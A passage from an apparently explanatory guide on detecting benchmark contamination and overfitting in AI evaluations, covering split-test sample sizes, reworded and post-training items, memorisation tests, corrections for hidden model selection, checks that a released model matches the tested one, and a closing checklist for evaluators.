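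A gap near zero does not rule out overfitting to the benchmark as a whole, because training on one half can also raise scores on the other, as Spiesberger and colleagues found. Opoku and Banahene saw a smaller effect of this kind when they trained a very small model on 60 of 120 items. Its advantage on the published wording over fresh wording rose by about 2 points, and the rise was just as large on the 60 untouched items, so a split test would not have detected it.

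### How many items the split needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a 5-point gap, each half therefore needs

n = 2.8² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / 0.05²

items, where p₁ and p₂ are the scores on the two halves. With scores of 73% and 68%, that is about 1,300 items in each half. Near the top of the scale it takes fewer, about 430 for scores of 95% and 90%. With only 500 items in each half, the evaluator would miss a 5-point gap more often than not, and could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

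An evaluator who cares more about the real gain than about the gap can reserve more than half of the items. In the example, disclosing 200 items and reserving 800 would cut the standard error of the gain from 2.0 to about 1.6 points.

Each retest on the reserved items makes them a weaker check for overfitting, even if the evaluator never shows them to the developer, because the developer can keep the changes that raised the reserved score and drop the others.

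The evaluator can slow overfitting to the reserved items by reporting only whether the score on them passed a threshold set in advance. The evaluator can also divide these items into batches and use each batch once. Four batches of 125 items allow four retests on unused items, but a score near 70% on one batch has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so only large gains would be distinguishable from chance variation.

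### Checks for when there is no reserve

Evaluators often have to judge a claimed improvement after the developer has had the whole test for months. Five checks can still help. In the table, a positive result is a sign of overfitting or contamination.

| Check | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly written items of the same kind | The old score is probably too high | The model did not depend much on particular items, but may have specialised in this type of question | The new items are harder |
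| Reworded or renumbered items | The model relied on the published wording, names or numbers | Little, because a learned item often survives rewording | The changes make the items harder |
| Items dated after training | The model may have seen the older items or their sources | Recall probably added little in this question format | Newer items are harder or cover less familiar subjects |
| Related tasks that the developer did not target | The improvement is narrow | The improvement is broad | The related task needs a different skill |
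| Tests for memorised text | The model has seen the text | Little, because models can learn an item without being able to recite it | The text is common or easy to guess |

### Fresh items and untouched comparison models

Testing on fresh items is the strongest of these checks, and GSM1k is the best-known example for language models. But even careful researchers can make new items harder than they intended, as the rebuilt image tests showed. To correct for this, the evaluator also gives the old and new items to comparison models that could not have overfitted to the old ones. Any drop in these models' scores from the old items to the new shows how much harder the new items are.

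Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show how much this correction can matter. They reanalysed existing results from 74 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, an older open model, with known exposure to the test. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the best ending for a passage, models that had not been exposed to the test scored about 21 points lower on reworded items. Without a comparison model, an evaluator would have wrongly concluded that all of them had memorised the test.

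Xiao and Cheng compared models' scores on the original wording of test items with their scores on a rewording, then subtracted the drop in an untouched model. Models trained on the test items still scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording. Models trained only on the official practice material showed no such advantage, but there were just two of them. Models trained on reworded test items scored 9.1 points lower on the original wording than on the rewording, so this comparison did not detect them. Testing with newly generated items detected them, with a corrected gap of 33.4 points.

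Subtracting a comparison model's drop from the suspect model's drop can be misleading when the two differ in ability. Suppose the suspect model scores 90% on the old items and 78% on fresh ones, while a weaker comparison model falls from 80% to 70%. Subtraction leaves 2 points unexplained. But under the formula used earlier to link old and new tests, the fresh items are harder by 0.54 on the formula's scale. A model whose 90% on the old items was not inflated should then score about 84% on the fresh ones, so about 6 points are unexplained. The evaluator should use several comparison models, including some about as strong as the suspect model.

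The correction also depends on the comparison models being clean. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, lists the need for a defensible reference as the method's main limitation. Xiao and Cheng had no clean reference for the 47 public models they tested, so they used the typical model in the group instead. They found unusual gaps in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, and rewording hardly changed the rankings. This comparison could not have detected memorisation that was equal across all 47 models, so it supports the rankings much better than the scores.

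### Rewording, renaming and renumbering

Rewording an item takes less work than writing a new one, but it can easily miss contamination. Opoku and Banahene trained a model on 100 multiple-choice science items, which raised its accuracy on them by 49 points compared with items left out of training. The model did just as well when they reworded the questions but kept the answer options, because the memorised answer was still there. Comparing its scores on the original and reworded questions would therefore not have revealed the contamination. When they reworded the options too, the gain was still 24 points.

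They also tested five open models, only one of which has public training data, on 200 arithmetic items and 200 science items. None did significantly better on the published wording than on the reworded version. With 200 arithmetic items, their basic test would detect a 10-point advantage about 95% of the time and a 5-point advantage about half the time. Their stricter rule, which also allows for the possibility that rewording made the items harder, would detect a 10-point advantage in only 5% of audits.

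Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem is a better test of memorization, because a memorized answer will be wrong. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also suggests renaming people and adding irrelevant clauses. It recommends choosing the changes before scoring and reporting results for both the original and changed problems, with intervals. Otherwise, an evaluator could try several rewrites and report the one that lowers the score most.

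In a software problem, testers can change the code as well as the problem description. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, renamed the files and functions in SWE-bench Verified's projects, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and checked that the programs still behaved the same way. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. In the three models tested on individual changes, rewording the problem descriptions alone lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4.

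To check whether the changes made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 problems newer than one of the models. That model solved 17.3% of them, or 19 problems, with or without the changes. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because losing about a quarter of its successes, as the same model did on SWE-bench Verified, would have meant solving only four or five fewer problems. Part of the drop on SWE-bench Verified may also be a loss of useful knowledge, since programmers who use a well-known library benefit from a model that knows its names.

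Any rewording will change some results by chance. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that models often fail an original question but pass its paraphrase, and often do the reverse. The 2026 study takes these changes as evidence that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination, so an evaluator should count changes in both directions.

### Items dated after training

A model can't have trained on an exam written after its training ended. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) compared five models' scores on 358 school exam questions from around June 2025 with their scores on a later set from March 2026, chosen by the same rules. All five scored higher on the older questions, by 3.0 to 7.0 points. This is consistent with contamination, but the newer exams may have been harder, although the paper matched the two sets by subject and format.

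Controlling for difficulty can remove an apparent advantage on older test items. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings, found no consistent advantage on older findings after grouping 40 tasks by difficulty. The sample was small, and results varied widely within each group.

The format of the questions also affects whether scores drop on material published after a model's training ended. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) wrote two kinds of question from the same research papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after their training ended. On multi-step problems that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher for the later papers. The fill-in-the-blank drops were small, but three other models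 lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on fill-in-the-blank questions from a different set of papers. So a model can have seen the source of a question even if its score doesn't drop on later papers.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that a real drop may reflect a legitimate difference in a model's knowledge of recent events rather than leaked items. The check is most convincing when the answer is itself a dated event. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on forecasting questions whose outcomes came before the end of their training, when the answers could have been in the training data.

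### Related tasks and memorised text

An evaluator can also test the model on tasks the developer had no reason to prepare for. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), two small models scored about 98% and 99% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, after training on its test items. GPT-4o scored 80%. Versions of the small models trained on nine other tests apparently scored 1.8% and 0.4%. Real cases are rarely this clear, because most overfitted models can still do other tasks.

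What the result means depends on which related tasks the evaluator chooses. If a developer says it has fixed a model's unit conversions, a fair test would use recipe or chemistry questions that require conversions, rather than questions about kidney disease, where a real fix would leave scores unchanged. The evaluator should choose the tasks and predict the result before running them.

Tests for memorised text check whether a model can recall the benchmark items themselves. Chen and colleagues gave models the number of a SWE-bench Verified problem and parts of its description, without the code. Experts then checked the replies for details that were not in the prompt. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%. A model that knows the project well might guess which file to change, so the recalled fixes are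 stronger evidence of memorisation.

Having seen the text doesn't always raise a model's score. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build working programs from scratch. It compared their code with the public originals in runs of 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three Claude models shared more than half of their code with the original on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. But a large overlap was far from a guarantee that the program passed. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work that also distinguishes storing an item from using it to answer.

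The same paper describes a test that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's published order than to shuffled orders. If it does, the model was probably trained on the file. The test would not catch a developer who received failed items one at a time, because the model would not have been trained on them in the published order.

An evaluator can drop the items it has flagged as contaminated and recalculate the scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the top ten entries on two coding leaderboards. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified, which would turn 70% into about 62%, and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. Before relying on the new scores, an evaluator should check that the flags do not depend on whether the model passed. A correct fix is more likely to resemble the official one, so flagging by resemblance could remove items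 the model solved without contamination.

### Discounting a record for undisclosed attempts

None of these checks looks for luck in choosing the best of many versions, and outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tested.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand. They divide the lead over a rival by its standard error to get z. They then calculate the chance that the best of k versions, none of them truly better than the rival, would lead by at least that much:

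average over G of 1 − Φ( (z − √r · G) / √(1 − r) )^k

G is the luck that all the versions share, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and r is the correlation between their leads. If r is close to 1, the leads rise and fall together, and extra attempts add almost nothing to the chance. If r is 0, the formula becomes 1 − Φ(z)^k. The number of attempts the lead withstands is the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%.

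Yang and Chen applied the method to an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard with 395 models and 28,659 items from six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be significant even if the developer had made only one attempt, so hidden attempts made no difference to the conclusion. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, and significance requires about 1.64 for a single attempt.

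The claim for first place was stronger, with a z of 2.61. It would still hold after 13 to 17 attempts if the versions' scores were about as correlated as those in public families of related models. For it to hold after 27 attempts, the number of versions Meta tested in Chatbot Arena, the scores would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. On a later edition of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead had a z of 3.01 and passed every variant of the test.

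Outsiders can easily overestimate the correlation. In one family of five related models, it was 0.90 across all the items but 0.46 for the average that a leaderboard would rank by. That average gave equal weight to a benchmark of 1,319 items and one of 14,042, so most of the random variation in it came from the smaller one, where the models' errors were less alike. The result also depends on the choice of sampling unit, which few leaderboard readers would think to question. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than single items, as the sampling unit, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92.

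A rougher calculation requires no guess about the correlation. Suppose one model leads another by 2 points on 1,000 items, and their results differ on 10% of the items. The standard error is about 1 point, so z is about 2, and a lead that large would arise by chance about 2.3% of the time. Dividing 5% by 2.3% gives 2.2, so the lead is still significant at the 5% level after two attempts but not after three. The same calculation allows 11 attempts for the first-place claim above. This method is stricter than necessary when the versions are similar.

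Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much the published winner's score owes to luck among the models on the leaderboard. Their method takes four steps:

1. Draw a smaller random sample of the test's items, allowing repeats (268 draws for a 500-item test).
2. Rank all the models on this sample, and note how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full test.
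3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), where m is the size of the sample and N that of the full test, and subtract the result from the published winning score.

The last step is necessary because luck affects a smaller sample more. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, the correction lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. It also puts 13 entries in a top group whose order the test can't determine. In 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

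Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on half of them. The largest correction was on a test of only 50 items. To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly chose a winner on half of each benchmark and rescored it on the other half. The correction cut the average overstatement of the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Individual corrected scores are less certain. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the typical error in a winner's score only from 2.0 to 1.6 points.

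Xu and colleagues correct for competition among public entries, so undisclosed versions would make the true overstatement larger. Neither method covers a developer who uses each result to design the next version. Testing the chosen model once on reserved items solves both problems, because luck on the old items doesn't carry over to the reserved ones.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Three facts that affect a score are usually known only to the developer. The table lists the records or access that would let others verify each one.

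| Unknown | What would settle it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of internal trials | A dated log of every version tested, with its score and the rule for choosing the final one | The developer could leave out runs on a private copy of the test |
| Training data | Permission to search the data from every stage of training, by wording and by meaning | The search may miss reworded copies |
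| Whether the tested model is the released one | A hash of the tested weights, system prompt and filters, which the public service can prove it uses | The developer may change the model later |

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer settled the list of candidates before seeing any results. They warn that the number alone does not prove the developer did this. An evaluator that runs a secret test can at least count the submissions itself, but for a public test it has to rely on the developer's logs.

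Giving the developer reserved test items to search for in its training data would disclose those items. The evaluator can instead let the developer search only for disclosed and retired items, or run the search for reserved items in a secure enclave. The search should include any practice questions that a language model generated from reported failures.

### Comparing the tested and released models

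If the developer won't provide a hash, the evaluator can compare behaviour. Before release, it asks the tested model the same 500 harmless questions twice. After release, it asks the public service those questions with the same settings. Two runs are needed before release because many models' answers vary from run to run. Suppose those two runs agree on 97% of the questions, but the public service agrees with the first run on only 90%. The difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so the two systems are almost certainly not the same.

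This doesn't show which system is better, or why they differ. The developer may have added a filter, changed the system prompt or compressed the weights to save money. The evaluator can check whether the change affects the score by running retired items on both systems. For a safety test, some of these items should be harmful requests, because a less cautious model could answer harmless questions exactly as the earlier one did.

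A match also applies only to the day of the comparison. Certificates should name the exact version and settings that the evaluator tested, and the evaluator should repeat the comparison after every update.

### A checklist for judging a claim of improvement

1. Find out what feedback the developer received, on which items and how many times.
2. Ask for scores before and after the change on items that the developer had no feedback on. Without them, treat the size of the gain as unknown.
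3. Check that the gain on those items is at least twice its standard error.
4. If the items are new, ask how untouched models of similar ability did on both the old and the new set.
5. Don't accept a good result on reworded items as proof that the model never saw the originals.
6. For a claimed record, divide the lead by its standard error. Ignore anything below about 1.6, and above that work out how many attempts the lead could withstand.
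7. Ask how many versions the developer tested, how it chose the one it published, and who has checked the log.
8. Ask who searched the training data, and whether they looked for reworded copies.
9. Confirm that the tested version, system prompt and settings are the ones on offer.
10. Try the model on a few dozen tasks from the work it is meant to do, chosen before seeing any of its answers.
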